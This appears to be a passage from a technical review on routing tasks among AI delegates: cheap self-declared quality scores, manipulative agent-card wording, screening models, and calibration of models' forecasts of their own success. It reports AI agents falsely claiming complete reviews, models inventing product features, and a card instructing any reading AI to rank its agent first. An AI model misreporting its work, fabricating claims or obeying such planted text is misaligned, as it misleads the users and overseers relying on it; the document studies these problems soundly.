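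There are two types of provider. A good provider's delegate succeeds at a task with probability r_H and a weak provider's with the lower probability r_L. Each provider knows its own type and can put any claim on its card for free. Routers see only the claim. They give more work, or pay more, to a provider they believe to be reliable. If B_H is the income of a provider that routers believe to be good, and B_L the income of one they believe to be weak, the gain from overclaiming is

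g = B_H − B_L

A good provider with a good reputation already earns B_H, so g is a temptation for weak providers only. (A language model may also overrate itself in good faith, which no incentive explains.)

Mittal's first theorem is that free, unchecked claims cannot separate good providers from weaker ones. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose routers trusted cards that said "expert" more than cards that said "competent". Any provider that had written "competent" would then switch to "expert", because the change costs nothing and would earn it more. In the only stable outcome, routers trust every claim equally and treat each provider as average. If r_L is 0.55, r_H is 0.92 and half the providers are good, routers expect 0.735 from every provider.

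A provider that makes its delegate more reliable has to pay for computing, testing and careful instructions, but the delegate is still judged by the average reliability of 0.735, which one provider is too small to change. Each provider therefore does better by not spending the money, and reliability across the whole market falls to 0.55. Providers whose delegates are already reliable may leave instead. One of them will leave if it can earn as much from other business as a recognised reliability of 0.80 would bring, because its income in this market is based on 0.735. If there are many grades of quality instead of two, each departure lowers the average and can cause another.

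Mittal's second theorem gives two inequalities that must hold for a costly test to fix this. A provider can earn a credential by passing the test, which costs a good provider c_H and a weak one c_H + c, since the weak provider has to fake an ability it lacks.

- A weak provider must prefer to admit that it is weak. It earns B_L if it does and B_H − c_H − c if it fakes the credential, so faking must cost more than it gains: c_H + c > g.
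- A good provider must find the credential worth having. It earns B_H − c_H with it and B_L without it, so c_H ≤ g.

Mittal writes the condition as c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H. If g is 0.37 and the test costs a good provider 0.10 (c_H), the extra cost to a weak provider (c) must exceed 0.27. With the same g, good providers won't take a test that costs them 0.40, so it fails however hard it is to fake. Meeting the condition makes separation possible but not certain. An outcome in which nobody takes the test can persist if routers hold pessimistic beliefs about anyone who does, and Mittal needs a further assumption about those beliefs to rule it out.

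Mittal also simulated the market, with reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.92, so the gain from overclaiming was 0.37. Half the providers had invested in quality at the start. When claims were free, almost no providers were still investing after a few rounds, and reliability fell to 0.55. With a screening cost of one and a half times the gain, 58% of providers invested and reliability stayed near 0.92. When Mittal varied the screening cost, the market switched between these outcomes at the point where the cost equalled the gain. Below that point, most providers overclaimed and reliability was about 0.65.

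The simulation used no real models. Mittal chose the reliabilities and assumed a perfect way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the results show that the program follows the theorems. But they can't establish how large g or c is for any actual delegate, and a router would need those values.

The routers in this model use the known share of good providers and ignore the claims, so they get the same quality as blind routing. They do worse later, when good providers stop investing or leave and average quality falls. A router does worse than blind routing only if it relies on the claims.

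### Whether buyers believe free claims

People at least partly believe claims that are free to make. *Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2005) studied baseball cards on eBay, where a card's value depends largely on its condition, which a buyer can't judge from a small picture. Professional graders charge $6 to $20 to rate a card's condition out of 10, but a seller can skip the grader and write "10" in the listing.

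Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions over seven months in 2001, including 372 for ungraded baseball cards. After adjusting for other features of the auction, they found that buyers paid about 33% more when the seller claimed a grade of 9 than when the seller claimed less than 9, and 51% more when the seller claimed a 10. They then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers who made the highest claims and half from sellers with middling claims or none, and sent the cards that arrived in time to a professional grader. The authentic cards were of about the same quality in both groups, but the sellers with the highest claims were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing.

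Buyers who relied on a self-declared 10 therefore paid more and ran a higher risk of fraud. They overpaid even though they discounted the claim heavily. In May 2001, one popular baseball card sold for an average of 94 dollars with a self-declared 10, more than 90% below the average of 1,450 dollars with a professional 10.

Language models behave similarly as buyers and sellers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told four models to write honest product listings from real catalogues while competing with other sellers, but the catalogues did not support 63% to 80% of the attributes the models added. Rewording the instruction as a strict order, an ethical appeal or a checklist did not reliably help. Only a warning about the penalty for lying made a large difference, and it worked on just two of the four models.

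The same models also acted as buyers. When shown two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added, they preferred the one with invented features at least 80% of the time, and one model chose it almost every time. A language model that chooses between agents by reading their cards faces much the same choice. The rates of invention may be somewhat too high, because a true attribute missing from the catalogue counted as invented. The four models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also no longer current. Product features differ from quality scores, but a score is even easier to invent than a feature.

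### The provenance paradox experiments

Prakash calls it a "provenance paradox" when information about where an answer comes from makes the result worse. The phrase comes from an experiment in the first LDP paper, in which a language model combined the opinions of three delegates on each of 15 tasks. The combined answers averaged 7.85 out of 10 without confidence scores and 7.65 with accurate ones. When one delegate had a false confidence score of 0.99 and a false "verified" mark, the average fell to 6.85. That is 1.0 lower than without confidence scores, or about 1.2 standard errors for groups of this size and spread, so chance could easily explain the drop.

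Even so, the false mark is realistic, because the draft *LDP Protocol Specification (RFC)* (Prakash, 2026) requires a "verified" entry with every result, and the delegate itself sends that record with its work.

In the follow-up paper, which is about choosing a delegate, Prakash simulated a pool of ten with true qualities from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven declared scores within 0.02 of their true quality. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their scores above all the rest. The quality of each piece of work was the delegate's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three routing rules: a random choice, the highest self-declared score, and the highest "attested" score.

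| Routing rule | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Tasks sent to an inflating delegate | Tasks sent to the best delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.68 | 0.17 | 25% | 6% |
| Self-declared | 0.55 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| Attested | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0% | 100% |

The self-declared result follows from the condition for harm, since 0.55 is below the average of 0.68. Its spread of 0.04 is about what noise alone would produce, so a single delegate with a true quality near 0.55 probably handled every task. In that case, the 100 tasks measured one delegate 100 times, and Prakash had chosen that delegate's quality, so a tiny p-value adds nothing. The outcome also depends on the inflating delegates being weak. If the best delegate had been the one to exaggerate, following the top claim would have given the best result.

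In this simulation, the attested score is the true quality, and the router reads it without error. The 0.95 is therefore the result of routing with perfect knowledge of this pool, 0.27 higher than blind routing. It doesn't show how well routing would work with real certifiers, who can make mistakes or rely on old tests.

One of the reported statistics is also wrong. Prakash gives an effect size of 9.51 for attested routing and says that it compares attested with blind routing. Effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For attested against blind routing, the published figures give

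d = (0.95 − 0.68) / √((0.17² + 0.04²) / 2) ≈ 0.27 / 0.12 ≈ 2.2

For attested against self-declared routing, the published figures give 0.40 / 0.04, or 10, and rounding would account for the difference from 9.51. The paper's conclusion reports 9.51 for yet another comparison, self-declared against blind routing, but its own table lists −0.98 there. An effect of 2.2 is still very large, so the ranking of the three rules stands.

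Prakash then varied the assumptions across 36 settings, combining four shares of dishonest delegates (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%), three ranges of inflation (0.10–0.15, 0.25–0.35 and 0.40–0.50) and three pool sizes (5, 10 and 20). Self-declared routing did worse than blind routing in 10 of the 36, mostly where at least 30% of delegates were dishonest and inflation was medium or high. In the original pool, the best delegate was about 0.27 above the average, so an inflation of 0.15 could not have lifted a below-average delegate over an honest best one. Prakash writes in the abstract that the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present", but every setting included dishonest delegates and 26 of them did not produce it. Self-declared routing still did worse than attested routing in every setting, so dishonest claims did harm even where self-declared routing was no worse than blind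 routing.

Finally, Prakash tried three real delegates: Claude Sonnet with a claimed quality of 0.85, Claude Haiku with 0.80, and a second Haiku with 0.95 whose instructions limited its answers to one or two sentences. Each routing rule handled the same 10 reasoning tasks, and Sonnet scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Routing rule | Delegate chosen | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Random mix | 9.30 |
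| Self-declared | Always the restricted Haiku | 8.90 |
| Attested | Always Sonnet | 9.30 |

Prakash takes the gap between 8.90 and 9.30 as confirmation of the paradox, but this is a difference of 0.4 points on 10 tasks, with no measure of spread. The tie between blind and attested routing is harder to explain, because it means that knowing the best delegate did not improve the score. If blind routing had split the tasks equally and each delegate had earned its usual mark, the unrestricted Haiku would have had to score about 9.7 for the average to reach 9.30. That would make Haiku better than Sonnet, and the attested router would have been sending every task to the second-best delegate. It is also quite possible, with only 10 tasks, that blind routing happened to send few of them to the restricted Haiku.

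Sonnet was both a candidate and the judge, which makes the marks even less trustworthy. A judge may favour answers in its own style, and this one gave 8.90 to a delegate that could write only two sentences, so it hardly distinguished between good and bad. Prakash, not a model, wrote the false score on the card, and the router followed its rule. The test confirms that a router of this kind will follow a false score, but it provides little evidence of how much quality the router loses by doing so, and none of how often providers inflate their scores.

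### Repeated dealing and penalties

So far, a provider that lies has never had to face the same router again. Mittal argues that repeated dealing adds to the cost of overclaiming, and estimates the expected loss as

expected loss = δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

where δ is the value of income in the next period relative to income now, and p is the chance per period that routers catch the lie. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.2, the loss is 1.8 times the gain from one overclaim.

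This calculation works for a good provider tempted to cut corners, because cheating risks a premium the provider could have kept. It doesn't work for a weak provider, which could never have earned the premium honestly. If detection only returns its income to B_L, it keeps what it gained by overclaiming and loses nothing. To deter a weak provider, routers have to leave it worse off than an honest weak one, for example by refusing to deal with it again. Suppose income equals believed reliability, as in Mittal's simulation. An honest weak provider then earns 0.55 per period indefinitely, while one that overclaims earns 0.92 per period until it is caught and nothing afterwards. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth more once the chance of detection exceeds about 7.5% per period.

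A ban does little if the banned party can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a community in which strangers meet at random, can see each other's full history and can take a new name for free. Members could sustain complete cooperation by punishing only cheats if names were fixed, but because a cheat can come back as a newcomer, they have to treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement can do substantially better if even a small share of members are malicious or make mistakes. Jin and Kato came across two eBay sellers who built up good ratings, took money for a series of goods they never sent, collected over 20 complaints and abandoned their accounts.

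A provider can easily escape a bad record by opening a new web domain, so even an honest new delegate has to start with low pay or minor tasks. Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, but it shuts out some honest members who can't afford it. An issuer could instead give each person a single anonymous identifier that they can't replace. For delegates, the second remedy would require someone to check that a provider isn't applying under several company names.

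Another approach is to make payment depend on the result. Porter and colleagues design a payment rule under which an honest report is the best strategy even in a single deal. When attempts cost nothing, the agent with the highest reported probability of success, p₁, gets the job, and the payment depends on the next-highest report, p₂:

payment if the agent succeeds = V × (1 − p₂)

payment if the agent fails = −V × p₂

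Suppose V, the value of the task to the buyer, is $10 for a contract summary, and the quality scores are probabilities of success. The reasoning model's report of 0.85 is accurate and the next-highest report is 0.80, so it earns $2 if it succeeds and pays $8 if it fails, for an expected profit of $0.50. If the small model's provider falsely reports 1.00, the small model takes the job from the reasoning model, earning $1.50 for success and paying $8.50 for failure. Its true probability of success is 0.55, so its expected loss is $3. An agent's own report affects whether it gets the job but not the payment, so inflating the report can only win it additional jobs on which it should expect to lose money.

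It is hard to persuade a provider to accept an 8-dollar fine on a 10-dollar job, and Porter and colleagues concede that the fines may be very large. The provider must also know its true probability of success, and both sides must agree on what counts as success. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, point out that even a truthful agent can mislead a buyer, since it may believe it succeeded when the buyer believes it failed. Their mechanism adds other agents' reports about the candidate, so a buyer who has dealt with the candidate ten times can also use the reports of someone who has dealt with it fifty times. Payment still depends on the outcome, so honest reporting remains the best strategy.

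When buyers can't verify success at all, the platform can rely on complaints instead. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues built, the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Their penalty applies only when a seller's complaint rate exceeds about 7.5%, roughly the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake. It then cuts the seller's rating, more steeply for highly rated sellers, whose buyers check less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

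The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They invented less only when the researchers also gave them a short note after their rating fell, advising them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have caused the fall. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of invented attributes fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. The economic theory assumes that a seller notices when lying reduces its sales, but these models responded to lost sales only when prompted.

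A router can't add such a note to another provider's instructions. But a person or company is usually responsible for a card, and providers whose revenue falls have a reason to correct the score themselves. Penalties are therefore more likely to work on providers than on delegates that write their own cards.

### Where self-declared scores are good enough

A self-declared score takes no effort to produce and is available as soon as the delegate's card is published. For a new delegate, it may be the only score available. A router that ignored every self-declared score would have no basis for choosing between newcomers, and might never send any of them the work they need to build a record.

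Small exaggerations also do limited damage. Suppose no provider understates its quality and none overstates it by more than 0.10. The top claim is then at least as high as the best delegate's true quality, and the delegate that made it has a true quality at most 0.10 below that claim. A router that picks the top claim therefore gets a delegate at most 0.10 worse than the best one, however many providers exaggerate. If they all exaggerate by the same amount, the router still picks the best delegate, because the ranking stays the same. A router that has checked a sample of claims and found only small errors can reasonably keep using the rest for low-stakes work.

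When one organisation owns both the router and the delegates, as in Prakash's first experiment, it has little incentive to inflate the scores. If the company with the contract renewal runs all three models itself, a false score only misdirects its own work. The scores can still be wrong because whoever sets them doesn't know how good the delegate is, and teams within a company can still have a reason to inflate them if each team's budget depends on how many tasks its delegate handles.

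Even in an open market, some self-declared entries are more believable than others. A provider that lists a weakness, such as poor accuracy on documents longer than 50 pages, loses work and would gain little by making it up. The planning agent could safely use that entry to rule the delegate out for a 90-page agreement, while giving little weight to the same provider's self-declared score of 0.95 for legal summaries.

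## Reading a delegate's description and its forecasts of its own success

A provider sets a score for its delegate and also describes it in words. Some routers also use the delegate's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at the task. The wording of a description can change which delegate a language model picks, even when it adds no information. A delegate's forecast is informative, but it tells a router more about which tasks are hard for that delegate than about whether it is better than its competitors.

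### How wording sways the choice

A router built on a language model reads the delegate's description, unlike one that only computes quality − λ × cost. The A2A format puts no limits on how a provider phrases that description.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a software tool's description affects how often a model uses it. They took requests that each needed one tool and offered the model two that did exactly the same job under different descriptions. Rewording alone made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use one tool more than ten times as often as the other. Some kinds of wording that worked on GPT-4.1 had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second, so the researchers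 ran every comparison in both orders.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with agent cards in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They gave 106 flight-booking requests to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, along with a list of cards that included an altered copy of the ticketing agent's card. Changes in the tone and length of the text were enough to shift most of the models' choices.

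Both tests used older models, and current ones may respond to different wording or to less of it. The competing options also did the same job, so a router swayed by the wording lost nothing. The tests measure how much wording influences the choice, but the harm depends on which delegate has the persuasive text. In the contract example, the planning agent loses 0.14 on its own scale for each task that wording diverts from the reasoning model to the small model.

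A router can cancel the effect of order, on average, by shuffling the cards for each task. It can reduce the effect of tone by converting every description into the same short list of fields, such as document types, languages and maximum length, but any false claims would remain.

### What providers write on their cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched the open web for cards with manipulative text. They probed 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two annotators independently read all the cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten, all borderline between benign and suspicious, by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

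The researchers' example of manipulation comes from a card for a cryptocurrency analytics agent. The description contains ordinary marketing text, a claim of 94.7% accuracy, and a sentence instructing any reader who recommends such agents to put this one first. That sentence sounds so much like advertising that simple keyword rules rated it only as suspicious.

About 9% of the cards therefore had text that the annotators distrusted, but this is not the share of delegates that misstate their abilities, because the annotators judged only the text and never tested the delegates. A card with modest, consistent wording counted as benign even if the delegate could do nothing the card listed. The survey also did not cover private registries and company catalogues, where providers may write differently because they know their customers.

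### Screening cards with a second model

A router can have another model read each card first. In the screening system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built, software checks the card's format and looks for tricks such as disguised characters. A separate language model then labels the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only make it return a wrong label.

The researchers compared nine models in this role and counted both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. The table gives results for four of the models on the 310 real cards.

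| Screening model | Untrusted cards caught, of 28 | False alarms, of 282 benign cards | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 agreed best with the annotators' three labels. It caught 89.3% of the untrusted cards and raised a false alarm on 5.0% of the benign ones, which sounds like a small error rate. But there were ten times as many benign cards as untrusted ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. In general,

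share of warnings that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the share of untrusted cards caught, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of all cards that are untrusted. In this survey b was 9%. In a registry where only 1% of cards were untrusted, the same model would be right in about 15% of its warnings, and a router that obeyed them would mostly be turning away honest providers.

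When judging only whether a router should trust a card, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 7 errors and GPT-5.5 made 17. But Gemini did much worse than GPT-5.5 at detecting deliberate attacks. The researchers altered each of 60 benign cards in ten ways, producing 600 manipulated cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of these and flagged one of the 60 originals. Gemini caught only 68.8% and flagged none of the originals. Mistral Nemo, the weakest model, caught 33.7%.

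The 89.3% is also uncertain because the survey included only 28 untrusted cards. The true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 96%.

### Forecasts for the task at hand

A provider publishes the card before the task exists, so the card can't include a forecast for that task. The router has to describe the task to each candidate and ask for a probability of success, which takes an extra call per candidate.

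A delegate's forecasts can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match its actual success rate, so that it completes, for example, 70% of the tasks for which it forecasts 0.70. They discriminate if they are higher for the tasks it goes on to complete than for those it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If every forecast is 0.10 too high, the delegate is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is unaffected because the ranking of the tasks stays the same.

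In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately to attempt each one. Every model forecast more successes than it achieved, but most distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at making this distinction, although in the Claude family they were less overconfident.

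Their second experiment attached payoffs to the forecasts. Each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers picked tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. A perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results.

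Over 512 such sequences, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about nothing. The models that improved became only slightly better at ranking tasks. They could already do this to some extent, but they profited from it only once they declined the tasks they ranked low. No model fully corrected its forecasts, which stayed above 50% on average even though the models had failed half the time. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those forecasts. A router can apply the same caution by requiring a higher forecast before it assigns a task.

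The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning in both experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. They left it on for some models in a third experiment, which used 499 real, multi-step software problems. Ten models gave a new forecast after every step. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

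In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software problems. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again when it could read the finished code.

| Model | Problems solved | Mean forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
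| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With 100 problems, the differences between the last two columns could be chance, but it is clear that seeing the finished work didn't help much. A plausible-looking solution may have reassured the reviewing agent. When the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points.

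Training can improve forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, according to the rule

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the model's stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model solved as many tasks as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

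This was one small model in a game-like setting. A provider would also have to choose to train its delegate this way, and a provider that wins work through high forecasts has little reason to. It could just as easily instruct its delegate to answer 0.99 every time.

### Why the highest forecast can pick the wrong delegate

Each delegate's forecasts have their own bias, so two delegates that both forecast 0.80 may have different chances of success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 software tasks, and three of them solved exactly the same share.

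| Model | Tasks solved | Mean forecast | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 5.4% |

A router that relied on these forecasts would rate Gemini far above GPT-5.2. For the auctions, Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring token costs, that price is 2 × (1 − p) / p dollars, where p is the forecast. Gemini's average forecast gives $0.15 and GPT-5.2's gives $1.16, while their true success rate gives $0.48 for both. The buyer's secret maximum was a random amount between $0 and $1, so Gemini usually got the job and GPT-5.2 almost never did.

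Each model bid alone against the secret maximum, so none took work from another. In this market, low forecasts reduced profits more than high ones. Gemini made the largest profit, 30 cents per task, because it solved most of the tasks. GPT-5.2 made less than 1 cent out of a possible 39.

Fradkin and Krishnan also had all six models bid against each other for 50 of the tasks. In one run the models solved only 23, mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won tasks that it then did badly. When GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks instead, the same models solved 27. But they had solved 29 with bidding in an earlier run, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

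Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested. GPT-5.2's low forecasts are an exception, perhaps partly because of the difficulty of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 93% on these tasks and solved 81%. On the harder problems that Kaddour and colleagues used, it forecast 99% before starting and solved 22%. Its forecasts changed little even though the problems were much harder, so its overestimate grew from 12 percentage points to 77. A correction worked out on one kind of task can therefore be badly wrong on another.

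### Correcting each delegate by its own record

Suppose the planning agent asks two delegates, A and B, about the contract summary. A forecasts 0.90 and B forecasts 0.75, so A looks better. On earlier contract summaries, A's forecasts also averaged 0.90 but it succeeded at only 0.60 of them, while B's averaged 0.75 and it succeeded at 0.70. The simplest correction subtracts each delegate's usual excess:

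corrected forecast = forecast − (mean past forecast − past success rate)

| Delegate | Forecast | Mean past forecast | Past success rate | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 |

B now gets the job, which raises the planning agent's chance of a good summary by 0.10. The correction still uses what a delegate reports about the particular task. If A forecast 0.98 for an unusually simple agreement and B forecast 0.65, the corrected figures would be 0.68 and 0.60, and A would get the job.

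Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, tested this idea with pairs of real models. Their system asks each model for its confidence on each part of a task, corrects that confidence using the model's record on similar questions, and subtracts a penalty for cost. For Grok 4.1, the correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.222 to 0.023. They then compared the system, with and without the correction, to the stronger model working alone.

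| Test | Single model | Highest raw confidence | Highest corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five tests, choosing a model by its raw confidence was worse than using one model for everything. After the confidence was corrected, choosing was better on all five, though the AIME test has only 30 problems. The gain on SciCode was tiny, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a correction based on competitive programming, a different kind of coding. The gain on SPIQA was large because Grok was better at finding the right figure in a paper and Qwen was better at reasoning about it.

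Correcting a delegate's forecasts doesn't make them better at distinguishing successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical rescaling cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts made after the work from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a rescaling moves forecasts up or down without changing their order, so the model was no better at picking out its failures. When AUROC is close to 0.5, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro, even the best possible correction produces little more than the delegate's average success rate, and the router could use that average without asking the delegate for a forecast.

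A delegate can also correct its own forecasts if it sees its record. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its past success rate and past forecasts. The average forecast across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the 79.0% of tasks the models solved. But on individual tasks, the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than predicting the average success rate every time.

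### A system that mixes forecasts with past success

In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) built a system whose agents decide whether to keep a task or pass it on. The system handles each task in four steps.

1. The system gives the task to one of three agents in turn, without looking at its content.
2. That agent states its confidence. The system combines this with the agent's past success on the same kind of task, giving the stated confidence a weight of 0.6 and the record a weight of 0.4.
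3. If the result is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. The bar is higher when stated confidence and record differ by more than 0.3. Otherwise the system works out the same figure for the other agents and passes the task to the highest, provided that it reaches 0.5. If none does, all three agents attempt the task and the system takes a weighted vote.
4. After marking the answer, the system moves the agent's record a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or towards 0 for a failure.

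On 700 tasks in reasoning, retrieval, coding, mathematics and common sense, the system got 82.4% right. A single agent got 65.3%, a majority vote of all three agents got 77.1%, and AutoGen, an existing system in which agents confer, got 73.7%. The new system used 1,382 model calls, compared with 2,100 for the majority vote. Its accuracy fell to 78.1% without stated confidence and to 79.2% when the records stopped updating.

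The test conditions were favourable. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, and all three agents were GPT-4 with different instructions, so their forecasts probably had similar biases. Delegates from competing providers run different models, whose biases can differ widely, as those of Gemini and GPT-5.2 did. The system also received feedback after each task on whether the answer was right, which a router with a contract summary may never get.

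Averaging a forecast with a record is also weaker than correcting the forecast. For delegates A and B above, Wang and Shu's weights give

A: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78

B: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.73

and the task still goes to A, the worse delegate. B wins only when the weight on the stated forecast is below 0.4. The average reduces A's exaggeration but leaves more than half of it in the result.

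### When the delegate reports on its own work

All these corrections require the router to know which past tasks succeeded. The easiest source is the delegate's own report, but recent evidence suggests it is a poor one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit within each model's context window. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

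| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were therefore misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, but their users had a warning.

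If a router counted every review as complete unless the agent admitted otherwise, it would record a completion rate of 86.7% when the true rate was 32.1%. Correcting forecasts against that record would leave most of the exaggeration and favour delegates that hide incomplete work over those that disclose it.

The rates may not apply to other work. Smyth and colleagues designed the five jobs to require thorough reading after simpler jobs failed to produce the behaviour reliably, and they refined the five mainly by testing Claude Opus. But long contracts also require thorough reading. A delegate could summarise a 90-page agreement after reading only the pages with "liability" in the heading, and miss a cap on damages in a schedule at the back.

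Delegation can make reports harder to trust. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. Using subagents raised the share of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models misreported it more often than when they worked alone, and the GPT models misreported it almost every time in both conditions. The researchers could detect the misreporting because they had the full logs, including those of the subagents. A router that reaches a delegate through A2A normally gets only the finished work and the delegate's account of it.

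## Measuring ability with tests and live results

If a delegate's own account of its work isn't reliable, someone else has to assess the work. A router's owner would normally start with benchmark scores, because other people have already produced them. A private test takes some preparation, and a live record exists only once the delegate has been working for a while.

| Source | Who runs it | What it costs the router's owner | What it can show |
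|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | A research group, a testing company or the provider | The time to look it up | How a model did on somebody else's tasks |
| Private test tasks | The router's owner | Preparing the tasks, paying for the runs and marking the answers | How the whole delegate does on the owner's kind of work, on the day of the test |
| Live record | The router | Marking finished work, and sending some tasks to delegates that may be worse | How the delegate has done recently on the tasks it received |

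### Published benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking them. It can quickly narrow a long list of delegates, but a high average may hide poor results on the kind of work the router needs. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine kinds of coding task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 42.9%, but GLM-5 beat it on algorithm design by 47.2% to 25.4%, and Qwen3-Max beat it on writing software tests by 82.7% to 39.2%. A router using only the averages would have chosen Opus for both. These coding scores are also weak evidence of how well a model would handle contract clauses.

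Work may also pass a test that its eventual user would reject. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems and an automatic grader that checks whether a model's code passes certain tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects behind these problems to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the automatic grader. They could object to poor code or damage elsewhere in the program, as well as to a failure of the main function.

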